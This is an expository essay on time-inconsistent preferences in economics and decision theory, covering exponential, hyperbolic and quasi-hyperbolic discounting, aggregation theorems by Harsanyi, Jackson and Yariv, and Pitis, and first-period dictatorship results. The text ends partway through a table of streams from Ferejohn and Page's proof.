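# Time-inconsistent preferences and whether to weigh value at every time step or only the first

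## What are time-inconsistent preferences?

A person has time-inconsistent preferences when they rank the same options one way in advance and another way when the time comes, and nothing they learned in between explains the change. Economists and decision theorists study such preferences mostly through choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Suppose someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because one more day hardly matters after a month's wait. When day 30 arrives, the second choice is also between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and they switch to preferring the $100.

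Two discount factors are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose each day of delay multiplies a payment's value by 0.99, and any delay at all multiplies it by a further 0.8. Then $100 now is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth 0.8 × 0.99 × 110 = 87.1. Seen from a month ahead, the $100 is worth 0.8 × 0.99^30 × 100 = 59.2 and the $110, a day later, is worth 0.8 × 0.99^31 × 110 = 64.4. The factor of 0.8 reduces both distant payments equally, so the $110 is preferred because the extra ten per cent outweighs the one per cent lost to the extra day's delay. On day 30 the $100 is immediate, so the factor of 0.8 reduces only the $110, and the preference switches to the $100.

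### Utility, value and discounting

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, review the model that economists normally use for such choices. It has two ingredients. The instantaneous utility u_s is how good time step s is in itself, leaving out all other steps. The discount function D(k) is the weight that the agent now gives to utility k steps away, with D(0) = 1. The value of the future as judged at step t is then the weighted sum

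V_t = D(0)u_t + D(1)u_{t+1} + D(2)u_{t+2} + …

Adding up value in this way assumes that the agent is indifferent between a steady life and one of ups and downs when the two have the same discounted total. The subscript on V matters more here, because the agent at each step, its "self" at that step, has its own V_t. The selves do not conflict as long as their V's rank the available options the same way.

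Three discount functions recur in the literature. In the table, δ = 0.99 and β = 0.8 as in the example above, and κ, which sets how steeply the hyperbolic weights fall, is 0.2.

| Discount function | D(k) | Weight of tomorrow relative to today | Weight of day 31 relative to day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^k | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κk) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 for k = 0, βδ^k for k ≥ 1 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

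A discounter prefers the $110 whenever its weight relative to the $100 is above 100/110, or about 0.91. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 therefore waits in both cases, and one with δ = 0.90 waits in neither. The hyperbolic discounter switches to the $100 when it is five days away, and the quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches only when the $100 is available immediately.

Saez-Marti and Weibull, in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, credit the quasi-hyperbolic form to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997), but the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk made the observation behind it in the nineteenth century. He wrote that there may be a large gap between an enjoyment available immediately and one that is not, but little or none between two enjoyments that are both far away.

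### Why the discount factor has to be constant

Ramsey (1928) gave the first clear statement of the problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asks how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments at all, but still worked out the case with discounting and insisted that the rate be constant. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, since both dates were more than fifty years away, but people in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate. For example, if the rate were 3 per cent a year for the first fifty years and 1 per cent after that, the generation of 1928 would value an enjoyment in 2050 at about 61 per cent of one in 2000, while the generation of 2000 would value it at about 23 per cent. Ramsey ruled this out because it contradicted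 the theory's assumption that successive generations act on the same system of preferences.

Paul Samuelson's 1937 article, usually cited as the source of the discounted-utility model, also uses a constant rate. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson's real aim was to measure utility and that he assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". Samuelson did notice that, with a constant rate, someone who discounts afresh from each new moment will still spend exactly as they would have decided to at the start. But he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities.

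Neither writer proved that a constant rate is the only one with this property, but Strotz (1955) did in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up by some final date and, at date τ, gives utility at date t the weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on the distance between the two dates. Under the best plan, a little more consumption adds the same weighted utility at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. Marginal utility must therefore rise over time at the same proportional rate as the weights fall. At a later date, the consumer applies the same function λ from a new starting point, so date t is closer than it was. The old plan is still the best one only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at the shorter distance as at the original one. This has to hold for every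 pair of distances, so the rate must be constant and λ(t) = k^t for some number k.

The argument is shorter in discrete steps, as in an example Strotz gives with years. Someone in 1956 who divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 compares the weights D(1) and D(2). A year later the same person compares D(0) and D(1). The two decisions agree in general only if D(2)/D(1) = D(1)/D(0), and the same reasoning for later years gives D(k) = D(1)^k, which is exponential discounting. If any two of these ratios differ, the person will reverse some choices as time passes. In the opening example the ratios are 0.99 and 0.792, so the person will prefer $110 to any sooner payment between $87.12 and $108.90 when both are far off, but will prefer the sooner payment on the day it is available.

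The weights discussed so far depend on how far away a moment is, but a weight can also depend on the calendar date. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26, which may count for more because the day is near or because it is a birthday. The extra weight from the birthday stays the same as the day approaches, so it doesn't lead the person to change their plans.

### Consistency, stationarity and time invariance

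Exponential discounting satisfies several conditions at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes three. Each concerns how a person at date t compares two payments, x at date s and y at date r.

- Stationarity: if both payments move by the same number of days and the judge stays put, the ranking does not change.
- Time invariance: if the payments and the judge all move by the same number of days, the ranking does not change.
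- Dynamic consistency: if the judge moves and the payments stay where they are, the ranking does not change.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency imply the third. Time invariance allows us to move the judge and the payments forward together without changing the preferences, and stationarity allows us to then move the payments back alone. Only the judge has moved, so the preferences are dynamically consistent. Time invariance and consistency imply stationarity, because we can move everything forward and then bring the judge back, which leaves only the payments moved. Consistency and stationarity imply time invariance, because we can move the judge first and then the payments by the same amount.

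A preference can therefore have all three properties, exactly one, or none. Gerber and Rohde (2013), in *Weighted Temporal Utility*, list the five resulting types and show that a suitable utility function exists for each. We can construct a simple example of each type with the tools introduced so far.

| Stationary | Time-invariant | Dynamically consistent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | δ = 0.99 a day, whenever one asks |
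| yes | no | no | δ = 0.99 if one asks this month, δ = 0.90 if one asks next month |
| no | yes | no | β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, applied afresh every day |
| no | no | yes | lasting extra weight on one calendar date, such as a birthday |
| no | no | no | quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a β that falls with age |

The second row shows that exponential discounters, often described as consistent, can be inconsistent. Frederick and colleagues note in a footnote that someone can discount at a constant rate today and at a constant rate tomorrow and still be inconsistent if the two rates differ. With δ = 0.99, the person plans to wait for the $110. Next month, with δ = 0.90, the $110 is worth $99 to them, so they take the $100.

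The fourth row shows that preferences can be sensible without being stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who wants wine on day 10 in particular. The preference disappears if the wine is moved by a day, yet the person never disagrees with their later self about what should happen on day 10. Gerber and Rohde give a more ordinary example, a person who expects to be richer in some years than in others, so an extra $100 matters more to them at some dates. This is not irrational if the forecast is right.

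The person in the opening example, who says on a single day that they prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, has violated only stationarity. They have not yet reversed a choice. The prediction that they will do so next month assumes time invariance, which Halevy complains most of the literature takes for granted. Someone can give both answers and still be time-consistent. For example, a student may doubt that an experimenter will come back next week with the money, and so take it today. If the experimenter does return in four weeks, the student may see little risk in waiting for a fifth, and will then wait as planned. Halevy's classroom experiments found students of all five types.

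### Discounting that changes with age

Strotz's theorem covers an agent that applies one discount function again and again. People do not obviously fit that description, since children plan months ahead and adults save for retirement. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let the function change with the agent's age in any way at all. Write d_t(s) for the weight that the self at step t gives to utility at step s. A policy is a rule that states what to do in each situation, and discounting is consistent if, in every possible environment, the selves at all steps agree on which policies are best. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds if and only if, for each step t, there is a positive number α_t such that

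d_t(s) = α_t · d_1(s) for every s ≥ t.

In words, each later discount function must be proportional to the first one on the steps that remain.

The proof has two parts. If the self at step t multiplies all the remaining weights by the same positive number, every V is multiplied by that number too, so the order of the options doesn't change. For the second part, suppose the proportions differ, so that the first self counts some step half as much as an earlier one, and a later self counts it only 0.4 times as much. The agent can have either 0.45 units of utility at the earlier step or 1 unit at the later step. The first self compares 0.45 with 0.5 and plans to wait, but the later self compares 0.45 with 0.4 and takes the earlier utility. The proportions must match for every pair of steps to prevent all such disagreements.

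Strotz's result follows as a special case. If each self uses the previous self's function shifted by one step, then d_2(s) = d_1(s − 1), and proportionality makes every weight a fixed fraction of the one before. The general condition also allows any other list of weights, however irregular, provided the agent assigns them to the steps once and never restarts the list. If d_t(s) = 1/s² for every t, for example, then at step 1 the agent gives the next step a quarter of the weight of the present one, and at step 100 it gives the next step 98 per cent. The agent becomes far more patient as it ages but never revises a plan, because at step 1 it already weighed steps 100 and 101 in that proportion. A hyperbolic curve makes preferences inconsistent if the agent restarts it at each step, but not if the agent measures it from a fixed date.

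An agent whose horizon slides forward with time can postpone a reward forever. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, or continue and collect nothing for now. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps that counts all of them equally plans to stop at step 10, for a reward of 10/11, and does so. An agent with a sliding horizon that covers only the present step and the next one behaves differently. It continues at step 1 because it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, and continues at step 2 because it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, but it never does and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 stops at step 3 and collects 3/4.

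For this reason Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the artificial agents in their theory a fixed lifetime, which the designer has to know in advance. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a sliding horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter remark that it seldom hurts them, presumably because few games keep raising the reward for delay. Small departures from consistency also matter less than the example suggests. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, an earlier version of the work, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that the loss, as the first self measures it, shrinks towards zero as the discount functions of different steps become more alike, so rounding errors in a constant discount factor will not make an agent wait for ever.

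### What has to change between one date and the next

People abandon plans for many reasons, and not all of them are signs of inconsistency. The most common reason is probably that they learn something new. For example, someone who planned to wait for the $110 takes the $100 after hearing that the payer is about to go bankrupt. Their earlier and later selves agree on this choice, because a good policy was always to wait unless the payer was failing.

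In the cases studied by Strotz and by Lattimore and Hutter, the agent learns nothing unexpected and only judges its plan from a later time. Strotz states that the consumer drops yesterday's plan without any unexpected change in tastes or new knowledge of the future. Today's consumer has yesterday's discount function "shifted forward in time", and this shift is enough to change the plan.

Changed tastes can also put a person's earlier and later selves in conflict, even if both use the same discount function or neither discounts at all. A change in what a person will enjoy does not by itself create a conflict. A thirty-year-old novelist may expect that at sixty she will enjoy gardening more than writing. If pleasure is what she cares about, she will plan for a garden, and at sixty she will be glad of it. The conflict arises if at thirty she wants her sixty-year-old self to be writing, whatever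 that self would prefer. Then the two selves assign different utilities to the same year, and their V's rank the same lives in opposite orders.

The causes can be hard for an observer to tell apart. Halevy notes that a student who runs unexpectedly short of cash will look newly impatient. Someone who sees only the student's two choices may mistake the effect of the cash shortage for a shifting discount function.

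### Whose valuation?

Economists usually defer to people's own preferences about their own consumption, a principle they call consumer sovereignty. Strotz thought that this principle loses its meaning here, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and deferring to one of them may mean overruling another. Strotz compares the individual to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, but in his own proportions. Each year the eldest divides up the income and then dies, and the next in line takes over. The current head of the family may want to tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, or to be extra generous to his favourites while he can. It is hard to say what respecting the family's wishes would mean.

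A modest starting point is the Pareto principle, under which the overall ranking should prefer one option to another if every self does. A stronger version requires only that some self prefers the option and none prefers the alternative. Under this version, waiting forever is worse than stopping at step 10, because the selves at steps 9 and 10, who have that step within their horizon, prefer to stop there, and all the others are indifferent.

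But the principle does not settle the choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. From day 0 to day 29, the person prefers to wait for the $110. They also prefer the $110 on day 31, because the alternative is then nothing. They prefer the $100 only on day 30, when they have to choose. This leaves open which day's V_t should guide the agent.

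## How can consistent aims add up to an inconsistent agent?

An agent can keep abandoning its plans even if it discounts each of its aims at a constant rate. This can happen when it discounts two aims at different rates and adds up their discounted values afresh every day. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril.

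Suppose an agent either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. The agent values play mostly for immediate enjoyment, so each day of delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5. Work pays off later anyway, so delay matters less, and each day of it multiplies the value of work by 0.9. To value a plan, the agent discounts play and work separately and adds the totals.

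| Plan | Value of the play | Value of the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan, as judged today, is to play for exactly one day. Playing today instead of working gains the agent 0.5 and loses it 0.3. Playing tomorrow as well would, as judged today, gain 0.25 and lose 0.27, so the agent plans to start work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the agent judges from that day, and playing again gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. It therefore plays, and plans to start work the day after. This repeats each day, so the agent never starts work and ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the worst of the four.

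If the agent cared only about play, or only about work, it would choose that activity every day and never change its mind.

### Why the average of two discounters is not a discounter

Work and play differ in what they reward and in how fast their value fades, but the second difference alone can cause reversals. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who share everything and enjoy it equally. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They choose the option with the larger sum of their discounted values. If they can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, the sums are 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

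The household behaves like one person whose discount function is the average of the two. Write w for Constantine's share of the weight, and δ₁ and δ₂ for the two discount factors. The household gives utility k days away the weight wδ₁^k + (1 − w)δ₂^k. For this to be exponential discounting with a single factor δ, the weights one and two days away would have to satisfy

wδ₁ + (1 − w)δ₂ = δ and wδ₁² + (1 − w)δ₂² = δ².

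But the average of two squares is larger than the square of the average, by w(1 − w)(δ₁ − δ₂)². This gap is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two discount factors are equal. With equal weights, Constantine and Patience's average factor is 0.65, whose square is 0.4225, while the average of their squares is 0.445. Together they therefore multiply value by 0.65 for the first day of delay and by 0.445/0.65 ≈ 0.68 for the second, which is a smaller discount.

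Over longer delays this factor rises towards 0.8, because Constantine's weight on the distant future shrinks much faster than Patience's and so hardly affects the sum. The household looks impatient about today and patient about next month. Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens in any group whose members share one utility function, as long as at least two of them have positive weight and different discount factors.

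Averaging consistent discounters can produce familiar forms of present bias. If the discount factors in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of their discount functions is exactly the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + k). The quasi-hyperbolic person who switched from $110 to $100 could also be a mixture, with a fifth of the weight on someone who cares only about today and four fifths on someone with a daily discount factor of 0.99. The weighted sum is 1 for today and 0.8 × 0.99^k for every later day, the same function as before. An economist who saw only the choices could not tell whether they came from one biased person or two consistent ones.

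### Why the agent adds its aims at all

Although adding values together may seem to cause the inconsistency, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes addition hard to avoid. Suppose that every individual, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles according to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These require a complete and transitive ranking that does not change when both options are mixed with the same chance of some third option, and in which no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, which is a weak form of the Pareto principle. Then the group's value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant.

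The Pareto condition implies that an option's value to the group depends only on its values to the individuals. If a fair coin decides between two options, each individual values the toss halfway between the two, and so does the group. The rule that turns individual values into a group value therefore always turns halfway points into halfway points. Such a rule must be linear, so the group's value is a weighted sum of the individuals' values. The individuals can be people or the separate aims of a single agent.

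Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms that do. One version of their rule scores each individual's worst available option as 0 and the best as 1, then adds the scores. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the value of play runs from 0 to 1 and that of work from 0 to 3, so work would count for a third as much as before. The agent would then plan three days of play before starting work. It would make the same plan every morning and never start, so better weights do not solve the problem if the agent reapplies them each day.

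### Three impossibility theorems

Harsanyi's argument relies on gambles, and a group might have some other way of combining its members' views, such as looking only at whoever is worst off. Jackson and Yariv therefore allow any smooth collective utility function. They consider people who share a single stream of consumption, each with a constant discount factor and a utility function of their own. They impose two conditions on the group's ranking:

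- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency, by which they mean that the group's ranking of two streams stays the same when both are put off by a period with the same consumption in front, and does not depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) proves that the group's discount factor must then be that of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group adopts that member's preferences, which makes that member a dictator. Different groups may have different dictators.

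The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, under which the second condition forces the group to discount exponentially with some factor d. If d differs from every member's factor, there is some change that every member welcomes and the group rejects. In Jackson and Yariv's example, one member cares only about the first period (a factor of 0), another counts all periods equally (a factor of 1), and the group uses the average factor, 1/2. The group has to choose between utilities of 10, 10, 10 and utilities of 11, 4, 16. The first member prefers the second stream by 11 to 10, and the other prefers it by 31 to 30. The group values the first stream at 17.5 and the second at 17, so it chooses the first.

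A change of this kind exists for any d. Let utility change by d² − s in the first period, by −2d in the second and by 1 in the third. A member with discount factor δ values the change at (δ − d)² − s. No member has δ = d, so if s is a small enough positive number, every member gives the change a positive value, but the group values it at −s. In the example, s is 1/12 and all three changes are multiplied by six. The rest of the proof uses a similar but longer construction to show that the group must also share the dictator's utility function.

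The theorem requires at least three periods. With only two, the group could use the average discount factor without ever overruling a unanimous preference. The theorem also requires that the discount factors differ. People with the same factor but different tastes can average their utility functions and remain consistent.

Voting does not help either. Add a third member with a discount factor of 1/2 to the two in the example, and a third stream with utilities 12, 4, 13. A majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10, and a different majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. But a third majority prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Unlike the median voter on a simpler question, the member with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome.

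*The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) reaches a related result for people who each have their own stream of consumption. A group that respects the Pareto principle can be consistent over time and ignore its members' past consumption only if each member's utility is additive and the group's ranking is a linear combination of those utilities. For the ranking to be stationary as well, all members must have the same constant discount rate. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) explains that a group that takes account of two different discount factors can never have a stationary ranking.

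Pitis proves a version for an artificial agent with several aims or several people to serve. The agent moves between states, its actions may have uncertain results, and each aim comes with its own rewards and its own discount factor, which may vary with the state and the action. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each aim, and the agent overall, ranks prospects by expected utility.
- All these rankings are dynamically consistent.
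- The agent is indifferent whenever all its aims are.
- The rule works for any set of aims, and every aim makes some difference to the result.

No overall ranking meets all four. Suppose the agent could follow either of two policies from tomorrow, and let g₁ and g₂ be the first policy's advantage over the second for each of two aims, as judged tomorrow. Judged today, each advantage is multiplied by its own aim's discount factor, so by Harsanyi's theorem the total advantage is w₁δ₁g₁ + w₂δ₂g₂. But a consistent agent must rank the policies today as it will tomorrow, whatever gambles they involve, so today's total must also be the same constant δ times tomorrow's total, or δ(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂), for every pair of policies. If the policies differ in value only for the second aim, δ must equal δ₂, and if they differ only for the first, δ must equal δ₁. In the Procrastinator's Peril, δ would therefore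 have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

The three theorems matter in practice because people's discount factors differ. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences between countries accounted for only 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. Even a married couple may have different horizons. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50 per cent more remaining years of life than her husband.

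### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose for others whose discount factors differ. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices that set the payments of a group of three. Subjects' choices never affected their own pay, which depended on a randomly assigned partner's choices.

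The experimenters used tokens of three colours to stand for three periods, because real delays would have brought in the subjects' own impatience. A member with discount factor δ received 1 cent for a blue token, δ cents for a red one and δ² cents for a grey one. In the main sessions the planners saw only the resulting payments. Planners in control sessions, who were shown the tokens and the discount factors, made much the same choices.

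In one pair of choices, the first member's discount factor was 0.2 and the second's was 0.9, while the third received 80 cents whatever happened. The planner first chose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones, and then between 105 red tokens and 160 grey ones, the same amounts one period later.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
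| 160 in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the sum takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second. More than a third of the subjects made both choices. Over several such pairs of choices, Jackson and Yariv classed three quarters of the planners as present-biased and only one person, less than 2 per cent, as time-consistent. About a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the sum, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

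Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this experiment tested stationarity rather than consistency. Each planner made one-off choices between fixed streams. To test consistency, the experimenters would have had to pay out the first period and then ask the planner to choose again between what remained of the two streams. The objection is right. The table also suggests that, because the planners saw only sums of money, someone with a steady preference for larger totals would count as present-biased. The experiment is good evidence that people combine other people's interests roughly by adding them, but it does not show anyone going back on a plan.

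A field experiment in Pakistan comes closer to that. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 community health workers to divide household visits between two days a week apart. The workers decided both alone and in randomly formed pairs, a week before the first working day and again on the day itself. On the day, individuals gave themselves about 9 per cent fewer visits for that day than they had a week earlier, and pairs about 13 per cent fewer.

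Differences between the partners' discount rates helped explain the pairs' bias, as the theory predicts. But the individuals were inconsistent to begin with, and the more present-biased partner had the largest influence on the pair. So adding up different discount rates accounts for at most part of the pairs' reversals.

### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal argue that a group can be consistent, and so stick to its plans, if the weights it gives its members may change over time. Jackson and Yariv take time invariance for granted, which means the group must weigh its members in the same way at every date. A ranking that is both time-invariant and consistent is stationary, and different discount factors rule that out, so the group can keep only one of the two properties.

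Suppose person i has starting weight w_i and discount factor δ_i. Millner and Heal prove that a group that adds up its members' values is consistent if and only if person i's weight after t steps is proportional to w_iδ_i^t. This is because the group initially multiplies person i's utility t steps ahead by w_iδ_i^t. When that step arrives, person i no longer discounts it, so the group has to include δ_i^t in the person's weight to value the step as it did before.

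In Constantine and Patience's household, the weights are equal on the first day. On the second day they are in the ratio of 0.5 to 0.8, or about 38 per cent for Constantine and 62 per cent for Patience. If the household must then choose between 10 units at once and 15 a day later, it values the 15 at about 10.3 and waits, as planned.

Pitis solves the problem of several aims with the same formula. The impossibility proof assumed that the weights w₁ and w₂ are the same tomorrow as today. Pitis's second theorem drops this assumption and shows that the agent can meet all the other conditions if, after every step, it multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor. In the Procrastinator's Peril, both weights start at 1. After one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The agent then compares:

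- working from now on: 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70
- playing once more, then working: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68

The agent therefore goes to work. The two numbers are the first day's 3.20 and 3.18, each minus the 0.5 the agent has already enjoyed, so the comparison must come out the same as on the first day.

Pitis calls the resulting rewards "non-Markovian" because they depend on the past as well as the present situation. The agent needs to store only one running number for each aim, not its whole history. The theorem fixes only the ratio between the weights. Their overall size does not affect any choice the agent faces at a given moment, but it would matter for comparing the agent's welfare after different histories. Pitis leaves open how to set it.

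Other solutions would change the problem. If there were a single correct discount factor to impose on all aims, the conflict would disappear. Pitis mentions this possibility but does not pursue it. The economists Feng and Ke instead weaken the Pareto principle, so that the planner must follow a unanimous preference only if later generations share it.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent whose weights change has to track how long it has been running. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) work out what this requires of an artificial agent that serves several people and maximises the sum of their discounted rewards. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of $1 million each in that year, and earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's yearly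 discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to expand.

| When the hotel expands | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The sum is largest if the hotel expands after exactly two years. An agent that looks only at the hotel's present state cannot carry out this plan, because that state is the same in all three years. If it recalculates every year with equal weights, it will always plan to wait two more years and will never expand. It can do slightly better by expanding with a probability of one quarter each year, which gives an expected sum of 13.67, but it needs to count the years to reach 14.11.

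Bahmani and colleagues prove that such an agent needs no memory beyond a step counter. They also give an algorithm that finds the best plan efficiently, provided that no two discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best plan that doesn't use a counter is NP-hard, even with only two people who receive identical rewards, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

Owners of real firms face the same difficulty. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies a company whose shareholders discount future dividends at different rates. If the company averages their discount functions and reapplies the average at each date, its dividend policy is time-inconsistent.

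Because the agent needs a counter, two agents with the same aims, situation and future will act differently if one started yesterday and the other starts today. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the older agent works while the newer one plays. Resetting an agent's counter gives it another day of play.

### Who gains from consistency

Some people will think it fair for the past to matter. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner with time-invariant preferences, reconsidering the split ten years later, would see two women with equal claims and unequal savings, and would give some of Bertha's money to Ada. A consistent planner would leave the money alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha. They show that the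 consistent planner ranks outcomes in the same way as a planner who counts each sister's utility from the day of the inheritance to the end of her life, with fixed weights.

Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of how successive generations decide, for example about how fast to use up a nation's oil. The citizens alive at each date will weigh their own opinions, and people who have died or are not yet born have no vote. They do not claim that this would be just.

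When weights change over time, the most patient person gains influence. Whoever has the highest discount factor keeps the largest fraction of their starting weight, and everyone else's share shrinks towards zero. Bahmani and colleagues prove that after a limited number of steps, the best plan is the one the most patient person wants, and the others' preferences only break ties. In the hotel example, Alice always gets her way after two years. The outcome can be harsher if people consume separately. Pakhnin remarks that in the standard growth model, the less patient members of society "eventually starve to death" under any plan that satisfies the Pareto principle, even if they are only slightly less patient than the others.

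The consistent agent in the Procrastinator's Peril has a similar drawback. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to 1/357 of what it was at the start. Suppose that on this day the agent can go to a festival instead of working. With its original weights, it would go if the festival were worth more than 0.3, but the changed weights raise that threshold to 107. They make the agent care as little about fun that day as it did on the first day, when the fun was still ten days away.

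The agent keeps its plans because its valuation on the first day decides every later choice, an arrangement economists call a first-period dictatorship. Pitis finds this unsatisfactory and suggests letting the influence of past weights fade with time, though this would make the agent somewhat less consistent.

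## Does dynamic consistency let the first period decide everything?

First-period dictatorship also arises outside the Procrastinator's Peril. Pitis cites a theorem from Ferejohn and Page's *On the foundations of intertemporal choice* (1978), which shows that dynamic consistency in the form of stationarity, together with some mild conditions, implies first-period dictatorship. Ferejohn and Page wanted to judge rules for choosing over time by properties such as fairness, and they concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". However, stationarity is not the same as consistency, and the theorem treats periods as voters in an election, so it takes some care to work out what the theorem implies for a single agent.

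### Periods as voters

A stream gives one outcome to each generation in an endless sequence. Each generation ranks whole streams, so it may care about other generations' outcomes as well as its own. A rule combines these rankings into one ranking for society. For a single agent, the generations are the agent's selves at different times.

Ferejohn and Page require the rule to meet the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow set for voting rules in 1951:

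- Unlimited domain: the rule works whatever rankings the generations have.
- Ordering: society's ranking covers every pair of streams and is transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every generation strictly prefers one stream to another, so does society.
- Independence: society's ranking of two streams depends only on how the generations rank those two.

Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, any such rule has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. The theorem does not extend to an infinite line of generations. Bossert and Suzumura explain why in *Multi-Profile Intertemporal Social Choice* (2012), using a result Hansson proved in 1976. Call a coalition decisive if society always adopts a strict preference that all its members share. Under Arrow's conditions, for any coalition, either it or everyone outside it is decisive, and the overlap of any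 two decisive coalitions is also decisive.

The overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive. Suppose everyone in one coalition prefers stream a to b, and everyone in the other prefers b to c. Society then ranks a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c. This holds even if only the people in both coalitions prefer a to c and everyone else prefers c to a. By independence, the result doesn't depend on where anyone placed b.

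If there are finitely many voters, we can keep taking overlaps until a single voter is left, but with infinitely many the process may never reach one voter. Rules without a dictator therefore exist in the infinite case, although nobody can write one down explicitly. An endless future thus seems to make dictatorship avoidable.

### Why the dictator has to come first

Ferejohn and Page rule out this escape by adding stationarity. If two streams begin with the same outcome, removing that outcome and moving everything else up one period must not change how society ranks them.

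A dictatorship of the second generation fails this test. Suppose whichever generation is second prefers x to y for itself and cares about nothing else. It prefers a stream that begins x, x, y to one that begins x, y, x. If we remove the first x from both, the streams begin x, y and y, x, and the generation that is now second prefers the other stream. The same problem arises for a dictatorship of any generation except the first, because periods drop off from the front as time passes.

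This rules out later dictators, but the theorem also has to rule out having no dictator at all. The proof uses four streams.

| Stream | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x | y | x | y | x | y | … |
| Q | y | x | y | x | y | x | … |
| xP | x | x | y | x | y | x | … |
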